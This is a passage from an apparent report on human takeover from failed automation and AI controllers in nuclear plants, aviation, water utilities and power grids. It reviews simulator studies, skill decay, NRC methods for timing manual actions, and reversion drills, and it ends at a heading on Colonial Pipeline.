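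Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack predictions on eight crews of licensed nuclear operators. The crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant and its control room, at the Halden research reactor project in Norway. Each crew followed procedures using a computerised system set to each of four degrees of automation, from fully manual upwards.

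Each scenario began with a routine test of the pressure relief valves, during which one stuck open. The procedure system could not continue because the conditions for its next step were not met. The experimenters then added a larger disturbance, such as a leak or a pump trip, that made the faulty valve matter again, and finally an automatic shutdown of the reactor. Crews could deal with the stuck valve by closing a second valve on the same line. Jamieson and Skraaning measured response time, task performance, workload and situation awareness.

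More automation did not significantly affect response time, task performance or workload, and situation awareness rose with automation instead of falling. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex workplaces.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect. Their most important objection is that the fault was in a valve rather than the procedure system, and a working assistant might well help a crew deal with a bad valve. Jamieson and Skraaning argue more broadly that automation has failed as far as its operators are concerned if it stalls because of a fault elsewhere. Both situations matter to a utility. Switching off an AI controller is closer to the breakdowns in the meta-analysis, while the Halden scenarios are closer to a controller that keeps running on wrong information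 from a sensor or valve.

The two sides also disagree about situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the experimenters compared the ratings with those of plant experts. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that the fault kept returning, so operators had to use this knowledge throughout the scenario. That is reasonable, but a questionnaire at the end can't show how long a crew took to understand the problem, which a utility would want to know.

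Operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty at higher degrees of automation, a statistically significant effect. Wickens and colleagues argue that such ratings deserved more weight. The ratings may equally reflect dislike of an unfamiliar system, since the same operators' measured performance was no worse.

Eight crews is also a very small sample. If the true average difference between two degrees of automation were half the standard deviation of the differences between crews, a standard test on eight crews would detect it only about 23% of the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the difference would have to be about 1.15 standard deviations. In their response, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning reported a second analysis that added two more scenarios from the same series of experiments. They put its statistical power at 0.94 and still found no significant effect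 on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This makes a large effect unlikely in that simulator but does not rule out a small one, because power depends on the size of the effect.

The Halden result is not isolated. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) had already presented it alongside three other simulator studies. In a 2002 study, mostly with engineers working alone, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance after a failure. The published statistics imply that only six people took part. In a 2009 study, automation brought a reactor from cold start-up to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched all the performance data for signs of people being out of the loop and found 17 probable cases. After plant experts examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning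 concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

Licensed crews might cope better than students because they have years of training on the plant, follow written procedures, and work in groups of three who can catch one another's mistakes. Jamieson and Skraaning go further and argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so no amount of laboratory data will predict performance in a real plant. That seems too strong. Expertise is not always enough: in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software acted on a bad sensor reading and professional pilots could not regain control. The direction of the lumberjack effect is probably right when automation truly disappears, but its size for a trained crew is unknown.

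A better test would take the assistant itself away from professional crews partway through a task. *Operator Response to Failure of a Computerized Procedure System* (Taylor, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2018) examines this case. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes more recent experiments at Halden on automation that fails in less obvious ways. In a simulated small reactor, automatic systems work against each other, hide faults or keep working toward their targets without detecting that part of the plant has failed. The operators take part one at a time, so the experiments will provide little evidence about crews, but these failures resemble a misbehaving AI controller much more than a sudden blank screen does.

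Few experiments have tested failures that arise from the way automation interacts with the rest of the system. Kanaan and Donmez (2024) sorted the failures used in studies of automated driving and found only two studies that had used failures of this kind. Most tested how people respond when a car's automation behaves unexpectedly or hands back control. Research on takeovers therefore covers obvious events much better than the slow loss of trust that would precede most voluntary returns to manual control.

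### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots are the best-studied professionals who have to take over from automation. They normally fly by hand for only a few minutes around take-off and landing, so researchers can study how years of supervising an autopilot have affected their skills.

Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly routine and abnormal scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. They graded the flying and asked the pilots at intervals what they were thinking about. The pilots' skills in reading the instruments and moving the controls were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose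 minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

A water operator would probably show the same pattern. Turning a handwheel while watching a gauge is easy to remember. It is harder to decide which of three valves to turn first, how much chlorine the new flow needs, or which gauge is wrong when two give different readings. A utility that tests only whether its staff can start a pump by hand is therefore testing the skill they are least likely to have lost.

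Fine control does get worse, though. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. The pilots used only the basic instruments to follow the radio beams that lead to the runway, and the researchers measured how far they strayed. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed more than short-haul pilots. Fleet type predicted accuracy better than rank did, and recent practice mattered more than total flying hours or time since flight school.

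Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) came to a similar conclusion using a different method. They measured how 66 airline pilots handled an aircraft manually in a simulator and compared the results with the pilots' flying records. Recent flying predicted performance better than career experience did.

These findings don't really contradict Casner's. A long-haul pilot can be measurably less accurate and still land safely, so an examiner would consider the skill mostly intact even though a statistician would say it had eroded. Neither Haslbeck and Hoermann nor Ebbatson and colleagues assigned pilots to practise more or less. Long-haul and short-haul pilots may also differ in the aircraft they fly, their fatigue and their reasons for choosing the job, so practice may not explain the whole gap.

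The finding about recent practice is a problem for utilities, where managers often rely on a few long-serving employees who ran the plant before it was automated. Thirty years of experience may be worth less than it appears if the last 15 involved no manual operation. Bainbridge raised a related concern in 1983, that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

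### Surprise

Participants in most simulator experiments know that something will go wrong. In a 2017 study, Annemarie Landman and colleagues had 20 airline pilots recover from an aerodynamic stall in a motion simulator, once when they expected it and once when they did not. All of them had practised the recovery and had just shown that they knew the procedure, but more of them departed from it when the stall came as a surprise.

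Landman's group distinguishes *startle*, a brief physical reaction to something sudden, from *surprise*, which arises when events do not match what a person expected. Startle passes in seconds, so it hardly matters in a process that takes hours to go wrong. Surprise can last much longer, because it ends only when the person finds an explanation that fits. An operator who blames a sensor for a controller fault could spend an hour replacing the sensor.

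The result also means that times measured in announced tests are probably too short. A crew that takes 40 minutes to reach manual control in an exercise it expected will probably take longer when the need is unexpected. The pilot experiments do not provide a factor for converting announced times into unannounced ones.

Choosing when to go manual avoids much of this penalty because staff know what is about to happen and why. A voluntary return to manual control from an AI controller should therefore resemble the announced stall more than the unexpected one. The exception is when the controller unexpectedly behaves oddly and people argue about the cause before anyone decides to switch it off.

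### How skills fade without practice

Operators might go a year or more without controlling a utility manually, far longer than most pilots go without landing a plane. Arthur and colleagues (1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on how skills decline without use. The average loss was 0.1 standard deviations within a day of training and 1.4 after more than a year. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person after more than a year without practice would do worse than about 92% of people did when they had just finished training.

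The short and long gaps come from different studies that used different tasks, so those figures don't form a forgetting curve for one skill. Many of the participants had also only just learned the skill, whereas an operator who ran a plant by hand for a decade has much more to forget before becoming incompetent. But the comparison between kinds of task agrees with the pilot studies. Performance declined less on physical tasks than on mental ones, and less on tasks where speed mattered than on those where accuracy did.

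Annette Kluge and colleagues in Germany ran the experiments closest to a real utility, using a simulated waste-water treatment plant. Participants learned a fixed sequence of start-up steps, went a couple of weeks without practice and then tried the procedure again. A refresher session during the break helped them keep the skill. The participants were mostly students and the break was short, so the experiments support refresher practice in general but don't show whether a utility should hold it monthly or yearly.

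A small decline in memory for each step can greatly reduce the chance of completing a long procedure correctly. If an operator has a 99% chance of remembering each of 12 steps in a start-up, the chance of remembering all 12 is $0.99^{12}$, or 89%. If a year without practice lowers the chance for each step to 95%, the chance for the whole procedure falls to 54%. The operator still knows almost everything, and would probably say so when asked, but nearly half of the attempts would now contain a mistake. A written checklist is a cheap way to guard against such lapses, but it does little for the judgement needed when a step doesn't have the expected result.

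### When AI advice is wrong or disappears

Most AI tools in grid control rooms only give advice. The risk with such tools is that people come to depend on the advice or follow it when it is wrong.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) studied how wrong advice affected 27 pilots who flew simulated approaches while ice built up on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail require different responses, and a pilot can't easily tell them apart. Some pilots had a display that showed where the ice was, some had one that told them what to do, and some had neither. Correct advice improved performance, but pilots who received wrong advice did worse than those who had none.

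Air traffic controllers may react in the same way, but the evidence is weaker. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave 20 experienced controllers a tool that warned of aircraft on conflicting paths. The tool helped them when it was reliable. When it was unreliable, they tended to do worse than without it, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.14). The 2014 meta-analysis counted this as no effect, as its method does with every result that is not statistically significant. *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, which Wickens presented at NASA in 2021, includes later work with controllers on an imperfect tool that proposes solutions to such conflicts.

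Showing operators more of what the automation is doing may not help when the automation is an AI that acts by itself. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found benefits when displays showed the activity of automation attached to individual components, such as a valve or a pump. These benefits did not appear in a third experiment, where the automation carried out whole procedures. An AI agent that runs a treatment plant is more like the automation in the third experiment.

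A medical study comes closest to measuring what happens when people lose an AI tool they are used to. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced it. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of about a fifth.

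The doctors still knew how to perform the examination. If the AI caused the drop, the most likely explanation is that within months they had become less attentive when searching by themselves. But the study was not randomised, and the patients or the workload may have changed over the same period. The doctors' task also has no direct equivalent in a control room, where operators work with many kinds of information at once. Still, a grid operator who has let an assistant sort 1,000 alarms an hour for six months would face a similar task when the assistant fails.

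There seem to be no published experiments in which grid or water operators lose an AI assistant partway through a shift and researchers time their recovery. AI4REALNET, a European research project, is developing AI to support the people who run power grids, railways and air traffic, and tests it on simulated networks. Researchers could use a simulated grid of this kind to have operators manage the same overloaded line with the assistant, without it, and after it has been withdrawn. They could then compare how long operators take to reach a safe state in each case.

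In nuclear research, Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) studied the workload of people carrying out a simulated emergency procedure on a computer, with two levels of automation. High workload is a useful warning sign because an overloaded person has no capacity left for a second problem, but it doesn't show how long a takeover lasts.

### From cockpits to pumping stations

Pilots take over within seconds, alone or in pairs. When reversion takes hours, skill accounts for a smaller share of the total, as in this hypothetical example at a remote pumping station:

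| Stage | Practised crew | Crew out of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and decide | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Drive to the site | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Work out what the plant is doing | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Reach the target service by hand | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Reversion time | 95 minutes | 130 minutes |

Lack of practice doubles the time for the last two stages but lengthens the whole reversion by only 37%. If the crew were already on site, reversion would take 50 minutes with practice and 85 without, an increase of 70%. Even the 37% increase can determine whether a crew finishes in time. With a two-hour buffer, the practised crew finishes with 25 minutes to spare and the unpractised crew finishes ten minutes late.

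The drive also gives the crew time to prepare, which pilots do not have. Bainbridge's manual operators needed 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for the process, and a passenger in the truck could spend that time hearing tank levels and recent alarms from the control room. This requires trustworthy readings, so if the utility went manual because nobody believes the data, the crew will have to start from the gauges when it arrives.

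Experiments with pilots apply best to work that stays in the control room, and less well to field crews. A dispatcher who loses automatic generation control (AGC) has to work out the state of the grid and start making corrections within minutes, alone or with a few colleagues, so the cockpit findings on surprise and mental skills probably carry over fairly directly.

These experiments include almost no teamwork over a distance. The Halden crews sat in one room and could see the same displays. In a utility, one person may read a gauge aloud to another, who works out a correction and phones a third person to make it. If each reading passes through two calls and one call in 50 contains a misheard number, about 4% of readings will arrive wrong. Asking the listener to repeat every number back would catch most of these errors but lengthen every call. Studies of pilots can't measure that delay,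 so a utility would have to time it with its own staff and phones.

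## Nuclear practice: proving that manual actions can be done in time

Nuclear plants already time their own staff, because regulators won't let them count on a manual action without evidence. If a plant's safety depends on someone opening a valve during an accident, the owner has to show that the person would finish before the reactor came to harm. Engineers call this taking *credit* for the action. They calculate how long the plant can wait, then have a crew carry out the action against the clock, in a simulator or on foot in the plant. The difference is the *time margin*:

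$$\text{time margin} = T_{\text{available}} - T_{\text{required}}$$

A crew that needs 18 minutes for a manual action and has 30 available has a margin of 12 minutes. It is harder to determine whether that margin is enough and whether it will be the same in five years.

### Manual actions during a fire

A fire can damage a nuclear plant's control cables so that valves close or pumps stop without a command. Operators may then have to leave the control room and operate the equipment by hand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains how to judge plans for these manual actions in *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007).

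An action is *feasible* if a crew can complete it in the time available, even if they succeed only once in three attempts. It is *reliable* if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate. The time available runs from the first sign that someone needs to act until the harm occurs, so it is shorter than buffer time if the trouble starts unnoticed. The time required includes working out what has happened, finding the procedure, collecting tools, getting to the site, doing the job and checking that it worked.

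The NRC expects operators who take manual actions during a fire to have no other duties at the time, such as fighting the fire or running the control room. They need a lit, passable route, and possibly a second one in case the fire blocks the first. If smoke could seriously reduce visibility, the plant generally gets no credit for the action. Radios must work in a noisy room, and through a breathing mask if operators may need one.

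Instruments have to show operators which action to take and whether it worked. One faulty sensor can produce two false values that appear to confirm each other. For example, a wrong pressure reading also distorts the plant's calculation of how far the cooling water is from boiling. Operators therefore need an independent reading, or a colleague who can go and look.

The rules for the demonstration prevent plants from making the actions look faster than they would be. The plant picks an established crew at random and may not limit the choice to the most recently trained. Tools stay where staff normally keep them, and people start from where they would normally be. If a valve's handwheel tends to be stiff, nobody loosens it beforehand. While the reactor is running, operators can only talk through steps that would be unsafe to perform. The NRC prefers that plants time those steps during a shutdown.

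### How much margin is enough

Even a careful demonstration leaves out smoke, fear and bad luck. In 2004, the NRC asked six experts how much extra time would cover them. A search had found no usable measured data, so the panel relied on judgement.

In one example, two operators protect a cooling system by pulling electrical breakers and closing a valve, which took 24 minutes in a demonstration. Each expert on a panel estimated how long every step might take in a real fire. Their totals ranged from 28 to 46 minutes, with an average of about 34. Closing the valve took 4 minutes in the demonstration, but one expert allowed 5 minutes for it and another 14, which accounted for half of the gap between the highest and lowest totals. In a second example, the fire had already closed three valves by the time the operators arrived. The demonstration took 32 minutes, and the panel's additions raised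 the total to between 43 and 60.

The panel settled on a factor of at least two, so an action that takes 15 minutes in a demonstration needs at least 30 minutes available. The NRC later dropped the rule it had been preparing and does not require the factor. The factor is still a reasonable starting point, but five of the six experts worked for the NRC, and none of their estimates came from timing people in smoke. A multiplier also poorly suits delays that don't depend on the length of the job. A locked door might add ten minutes whether the job takes five minutes or an hour, so doubling probably allows too little time for very short actions and too much for long ones.

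The American Nuclear Society, which writes standards for the industry, started from fixed times instead. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a conference paper from General Electric, describes the 1984 version of the society's standard, ANS-58.8, as simple timing requirements that designers used early on to decide whether an operator could start a safety system or it had to start automatically. The society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) also set minimum intervals, and real crews should normally act faster than these. The intervals are a check on a design, so a plant can't use them to set crew sizes or measure how fast its own staff are. Before convening its panel, the NRC considered using the standard's data for manual actions in fires. It rejected the data because they were too broad, were probably too cautious for most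 of those actions, and lacked a clear technical basis.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses a simpler rule. Its *Early initiation of safety systems* advises inspectors that engineered safety systems should keep a plant within safe limits for about 30 minutes without anyone acting. A water utility could adopt the same rule for many of its pumps, but a grid operator could not apply it to balancing by telephone, which has to start within minutes.

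The NRC also considered automating more operator actions. In 1982, its staff assumed that trained operators fail once in 100 attempts under high stress and once in 1,000 when they have more time, and that automatic controls fail once in 10,000. NRC's *Item B-17* estimates that the change would have cost $72 million and avoided 7,800 person-rem of radiation exposure, or about $9,200 per person-rem. The staff warned that a better analysis might change the result by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. In 2000 they closed the issue without new requirements, citing better training, plant-specific simulators and improved emergency procedures. Because the failure rates were assumed, they are not a substitute for measurements of a utility's own operators.

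### People as the backup for digital controls

One hidden defect can stop a control computer and its backup if both run the same software, as in Britain's flight-planning failure. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) allows a plant to use operators as the backup if it meets four conditions. The plant must show that the manual action is feasible and reliable. The equipment operators use must be unlikely to share the defect. Operators must be able to reach that equipment, and it must work in accident conditions. Finally, the displays and controls must be good enough to keep the plant within its operating limits.

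Under the second condition, manual controls should be wired in downstream of any equipment that the defect could affect, so that the failed computer isn't between the operator and the pump. Many utilities could check this from their drawings. A selector switch on the pump's own panel usually works as a backup for an AI controller, but a "manual" button on a touchscreen doesn't if it only sends a request to the same controller.

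NRC (2016) describes how to time these actions, in four phases:

1. Analysts break the action into parts and estimate the time for each. They assume the smallest crew the plant's licence allows and include the time to call in anyone else. One acceptable margin is the longest time needed to recover from any single plausible mistake.
2. People who did not do the analysis check it, for example with a mock-up or a walk-through. If the margin is small, such as less than 30 minutes, they use at least two methods, and the NRC examines the case more closely.
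3. Every crew performs the action in a full-scope simulator. Staff who work outside the control room use the real equipment or an accurate copy, and the test covers their travel and communication.
4. The plant monitors whether crews can still do it.

To pass the third phase, the crews' average time must not exceed the estimate. Each crew's time plus the margin must also be less than the time available, because any crew might be the one on duty. Suppose the estimate is 20 minutes, the margin is 6, and 30 minutes are available. Crew times of 15, 18 and 23 minutes would pass, because the average is below 20 and the slowest time plus the margin is 29. If the slowest crew had taken 25 minutes, the average would still be below 20, but the action would fail because that crew would need 31 minutes with the margin.

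### Keeping the list up to date

Many plants manage these results through a time-critical operator action programme. The programme's main record lists every action that has a deadline, along with the calculation behind the deadline and the latest measured time. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed 2024) covers this work more fully than the earlier editions, with methods for identifying, calculating, validating, tracking and documenting the times.

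A change to the equipment, procedure or training can make the recorded time for a manual action wrong. In *Application of Human Reliability Analysis to DI&C Control Room Modernization*, NRC analysts Xing and Chang write that digital upgrades to control rooms create new operator actions and change existing ones. The NRC also warns that the intervals in the 1994 standard came from tests on analogue controls and may be inaccurate for digital ones. A utility would also have reason to retest after a lock is replaced, a depot moves or the only person who knew the valves retires.

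Plants don't have to repeat the full set of simulator tests periodically, but the NRC expects them to keep monitoring and correct problems promptly. For fires, crews should repeat the more complex actions from time to time, while ordinary training can cover the simple ones. If a later demonstration takes too long, the plant has to change the action or find another form of protection.

Inspectors can read the records on site and ask to watch a demonstration. Under the NRC's *Inspection Manual*, they also assess licensed operators during requalification exams, in training exercises and at work in the control room. *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, one plant's assessment of its manual actions for fires using NUREG-1852, is 98 pages long, is in its ninth revision and includes photographs of the equipment that operators would handle. A small utility would struggle to maintain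 a document that long, but it could easily put a photograph of the right valve in each station's procedure.

### Operators with degraded displays

Digital controls can also degrade without failing completely, leaving operators with a working screen that shows some wrong information. Brookhaven National Laboratory studied this problem for the NRC and reported the first version of the work in *The Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems on Human-system Interfaces* (O'Hara, Gunther and Martinez-Guridi, 2010). The final version, NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025), draws on standards, experiments, operating experience and past failures. It also examines how faults in a digital feedwater controller, which regulates the water supply to a plant's steam generators, would affect operators.

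One display in the NRC study shows a tank's level together with the flow in and out, which any water operator would recognise. If 50 cubic metres an hour enter the tank and 40 leave, the level should rise. If it stays still, the operator knows that a sensor is wrong or the tank is leaking. But if the outflow figure is calculated from the inflow and the level, it will show 50, and everything will look consistent. Displays therefore need to distinguish sensor readings from values calculated by software.

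The study was meant to help reviewers judge whether displays let operators detect and manage such faults, and the NRC added the resulting guidance to its display guidelines in 2020. The guidance is more useful for deciding what operators should see than for estimating how many minutes a bad display would delay them. A utility could measure that delay by giving operators a false reading in a timed exercise and recording when they stop believing it.

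### The chance of running out of time

A fixed margin treats a crew as either fast enough or too slow. Human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people fail at a task, uses probabilities instead. In the NRC's method, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS), one part of the result is the chance that the time required exceeds the time available. If both times follow normal distributions and are independent, that chance is

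$$P_t = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_r}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_r^2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu_a$ and $\mu_r$ are the average times available and required, $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_r$ are their standard deviations, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution below the point $z$ standard deviations above the average.

Suppose crews need 18 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and exactly 30 are available. The deadline is (30 − 18) ÷ 4, or 3 standard deviations above the average, so the chance of missing it is 0.13%. If the time available also varies, with a standard deviation of 3, the combined standard deviation is √(16 + 9), or 5. The deadline is then only 2.4 standard deviations away, and the chance of missing it rises to 0.8%, even though the average margin is still 12 minutes.

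Crews can also fail with time to spare, for instance by misreading the situation. IDHEAS combines this chance, $P_c$, with the first:

$$P = 1 - (1 - P_t)(1 - P_c)$$

With $P_t$ at 0.8% and $P_c$ at 1%, the total is 1.8%. Giving the crew another hour would only reduce it to about 1%, unless the extra time also helped them notice and correct a mistake.

These small probabilities depend on the shape of the distribution. Task times usually have a longer tail on the slow side, because a job can run late by much more than it can finish early. With a lognormal distribution, which has such a tail, the same average of 18 minutes and standard deviation of 4 give a 0.74% chance of missing a fixed 30-minute deadline, more than five times the chance with a normal distribution.

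Underestimating the average is a much bigger problem. Suppose the 18 minutes came from a demonstration, and a real event slows people down by 43%, the average increase in the NRC panel's 24-minute example. The average time would rise to 25.7 minutes and, with the combined standard deviation still at 5 minutes, the crew would miss the deadline about 20% of the time instead of 0.8%. This action would have failed the panel's factor-of-two test, since 18 minutes of work would need 36 minutes available. Analysts should correct for the difference between a demonstration and a real event before calculating any probability.

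The times may be estimates. Choi, Kang and Jung (2024) interviewed nuclear operators to estimate how long manual actions would take during a fire, then included the actions in a risk model. Interviews cost less than demonstrations, but the NRC cautions that times based on expert judgement are open to bias and that their uncertainty is hard to quantify.

### Taking a pumping station to local control

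The same steps work for a remote pumping station in a hypothetical water system. The undesirable outcome is unsafe pressure in the highest street. The tank holds 240 cubic metres above the level at which pressure there becomes unsafe, and customers use 120 cubic metres an hour at the busiest time, so a full tank lasts two hours after the pump stops. The control room has no alarm for a stopped pump, but the low-level alarm sounds after 20 minutes, which leaves 100 minutes available.

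The utility picks an operator at random and times the job. It then adds 15 minutes to the driving time to allow for bad traffic and doubles all the other times.

| Stage | Time in the trial | Time with allowances |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the problem and decide to act | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Drive to the station | 45 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Get in and check the gauges | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
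| Switch to local control and restore pressure | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Total | 80 minutes | 130 minutes |

In the NRC's terms, the action is feasible because the trial finished with 20 minutes to spare, but it is not yet reliable because the time with allowances exceeds the time available by 30 minutes. Two changes would close that gap without requiring the operator to work faster. An alarm that sounds as soon as the pump stops would recover 20 minutes, and keeping another 20 cubic metres in the tank would provide the other 10.

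A small utility has no full-scope simulator, but it has an advantage over a nuclear plant because it can usually switch a real pump to local control when demand is low and the tank is full. The operator can then turn the actual switch instead of describing how to turn it. The utility also has no library of analysed accidents from which to take the time available for manual action. For a tank, it can estimate that time by stopping the pump, recording how fast the level falls and scaling the result to peak demand. It can't test chemical dosing this way, because that would send badly treated water to customers. It would have to use flows and pipe volumes to calculate how long the water would take to reach them.

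The analogy is weakest on staffing. A department of two can time both operators in a morning, and so test every crew as the NRC prefers. But it probably can't keep anyone free of other duties, and when one operator is on holiday, the other works alone. Timing two people once each also shows almost nothing about how much the times vary, so the department would have to guess the variation, and the probability formula's result would look more precise than it is. The allowances in the table are a better choice for a small utility. A large grid operator with several shifts and a training simulator could reasonably use both.

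The NRC's fire guidance also describes *preventive* actions, which operators take without further diagnosis once a plant has confirmed a fire. A water utility could write a similar rule for switching off an AI controller that doses chlorine. If two hand tests in a row disagreed with the controller's reading by more than a set amount, the operator would switch to local control and investigate afterwards. This would remove most of the time staff might otherwise spend arguing about whether the controller is at fault.

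The controller may have moved valves or changed doses before anyone runs the tests, as the fire did in the panel's second example. At least one timed trial should therefore start with the equipment in the wrong position.

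## Reversion drills: what airlines and utilities rehearse, and what the drills can show

Nuclear plants time manual actions to prove that a crew can finish them. Airlines rehearse manual flying mainly because pilots lose some of the skill without practice. US rules specify which manoeuvres airline pilots must fly by hand and how often.

### What airline pilots have to practise

A federal regulation (14 CFR 121.423) requires US airline pilots to complete a set of manoeuvres in an advanced full-motion simulator at least every 24 months. They fly by hand at very low speed, fly a departure and an arrival on instruments, fly without a reliable airspeed reading, and recover from stalls and from upsets, in which the aircraft has rolled or pitched far outside its normal range. Every 36 months they practise recovering from a bounced landing. A separate rule requires three take-offs and landings in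 the previous 90 days, which fits the finding from simulator studies that recent practice matters more than long experience.

The airspeed exercise is the most useful model for a utility. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. Pilots now practise setting a pitch and engine power known to give a safe speed before working out which instrument is wrong. A water operator who doubts the readings could similarly set the pump and chemical dose to values known to suit that time of day before checking the gauges.

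The Federal Aviation Administration's circular on flightpath management, AC 120-123 (2022), encourages airlines to have a policy on when pilots should fly by hand on ordinary flights and to give them opportunities to do so. The circular is guidance, so airlines can decide how much of this practice happens on passenger flights and how much in simulators.

A simulator can safely reproduce a stall or a failed sensor, but sessions are expensive and months apart. Line flying gives pilots regular practice in a real aircraft, but only in easy conditions, because flying manually takes up attention and gives the other pilot more to do. Crews normally let the autopilot hold altitude between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, where aircraft pass only 1,000 feet above one another.

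Airlines used to practise dangerous failures in real aircraft. In 1967, a Delta Air Lines DC-8 crashed near New Orleans while its crew was practising an approach with two engines at idle. All six people on board and 13 on the ground died. Airlines have since moved that kind of training to simulators.

A utility could divide its practice in the same way. Operators could run one pump by hand for an hour every week, when the tank is full, and rehearse contaminated water or a collapsing grid in a simulator or a tabletop exercise. The weekly sessions would total 52 hours a year, compared with eight for a single eight-hour annual drill, and would be easier to share among the staff. But they wouldn't show how long a reversion takes, because the operator is already standing beside the pump.

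### Restoring a grid without SCADA

Airline rules barely cover how to organise dozens of people over a large area, which is most of the work when a grid operator loses SCADA. Eight grid organisations told FERC in 2017 that they could restore power without SCADA, though more slowly and with more staff. They had considered five situations, ranging from a few failed terminals at substations to the complete loss of SCADA or the EMS.

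The eight companies' answers are weaker evidence than they sound, because FERC relied on documents, discussions and site visits rather than live trials. It also did not choose the companies at random, but sought organisations with a reputation for competence in this area, preferably with experience of blackouts or severe storms. Even eight successful live trials at randomly chosen companies would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%.

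One organisation in the review planned to keep crews at *base* substations and have them inspect *route* substations on fixed circuits. Crews would visit *non-route* substations only when something like storm damage required it. The organisation wanted to give operators a first picture of the grid, save backup power for later in the restoration, and then keep the picture up to date without a crew at every site.

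A drill can measure how up to date that picture would be. Suppose a crew covers six substations, spending 10 minutes at each and driving 20 minutes between them. A full circuit takes three hours, so the control room's latest reading from each substation is an hour and a half old on average and three hours old at worst. The driving times are easy to check at night or in snow, and any error in them changes the age of every reading.

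Drills can also test call-out lists. Some organisations told FERC that lists assigning named people to named substations were hard to keep current because of holidays and illness. If a plan needs 20 people and a surprise call at 3 a.m. reaches 70% of those on the list, a list of 29 names will yield about 20 people on average. To be about 95% sure of getting 20, the company would need around 35 names, and more if the emergency keeps many people at home.

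Several organisations would also send line maintenance and construction staff to read meters at substations. One had recently held restoration training without SCADA or the EMS. The feedback revealed a gap that a written plan had missed, so the organisation decided to give these staff periodic refresher training.

Drills also need to cover telephones. Participants worried that mobile networks would be overloaded and that the delay and limited capacity of satellite phones would make conversations harder. Some already had control-room staff use the backup phones throughout a restoration exercise instead of just checking that they worked. FERC recommended that everyone practise restoration without SCADA or normal communications.

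### The "spare tire" list

NATF uses the term "spare tire" operation for running a live grid without its control systems. NATF's ranking of 11 capabilities, based on a limited survey of companies, makes a good checklist for a drill. The measures in the right-hand column are suggestions, not part of the paper.

| Rank | Capability | What a drill could record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voice links with outside parties | Time to reach each neighbour and power station on backup phones |
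| 2 | Voice links with own staff | Share of readings misheard |
| 3 | Area control error | Minutes between updates, and accuracy |
| 4 | Frequency readings | Whether a meter works without SCADA |
| 5 | Monitoring and control of the transmission network | Age of the oldest reading, and time to carry out a switching order |
| 6 | Generation dispatch and AGC | Area control error while dispatching by telephone |
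| 7 | Sending people to substations | Time until each site has someone |
| 8 | State estimator and contingency analysis | Time to get an answer from an offline study |
| 9 | Scheduling exchanges with neighbours | Number of schedules that don't match |
| 10 | Offline power-flow analysis | Difference between the model and actual line flows |
| 11 | Load and wind forecasts | Forecast error without the usual software |

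At least half of the companies that answered had more than a primary and a backup system for each of the top four items. The lower items often had less protection. Sending people to substations ranks only seventh, although much of item 5 depends on it when SCADA is unavailable.

NATF concluded that companies could not keep this up indefinitely, and warned that their procedures might not cover a long emergency in detail. A sketch in the paper shows that companies' ability to keep operating falls sooner when people do many operations by hand than when they do only selected ones. The sketch has no measured values, so a company can't use the paper to determine whether its limit is three days or three weeks.

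Ordinary emergencies are unlikely to provide that figure. In *Written Testimony* to a US Senate committee, Galloway (2018), NATF's president, noted that weather influenced nine of the ten most severe outages between 2008 and 2016. Crews therefore get plenty of practice repairing storm damage, but presumably with most of their control systems working. Some of the best recent recoveries also depended on automation. Florida Power & Light cut its customers' average outage from 5.4 days in the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 to 2.3 days in Hurricane Irma in 2017, after strengthening its lines and installing over 80,000 automated devices. A company that improves this way has a better baseline, but it also has more to lose during manual operation.

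### Colonial Pipeline

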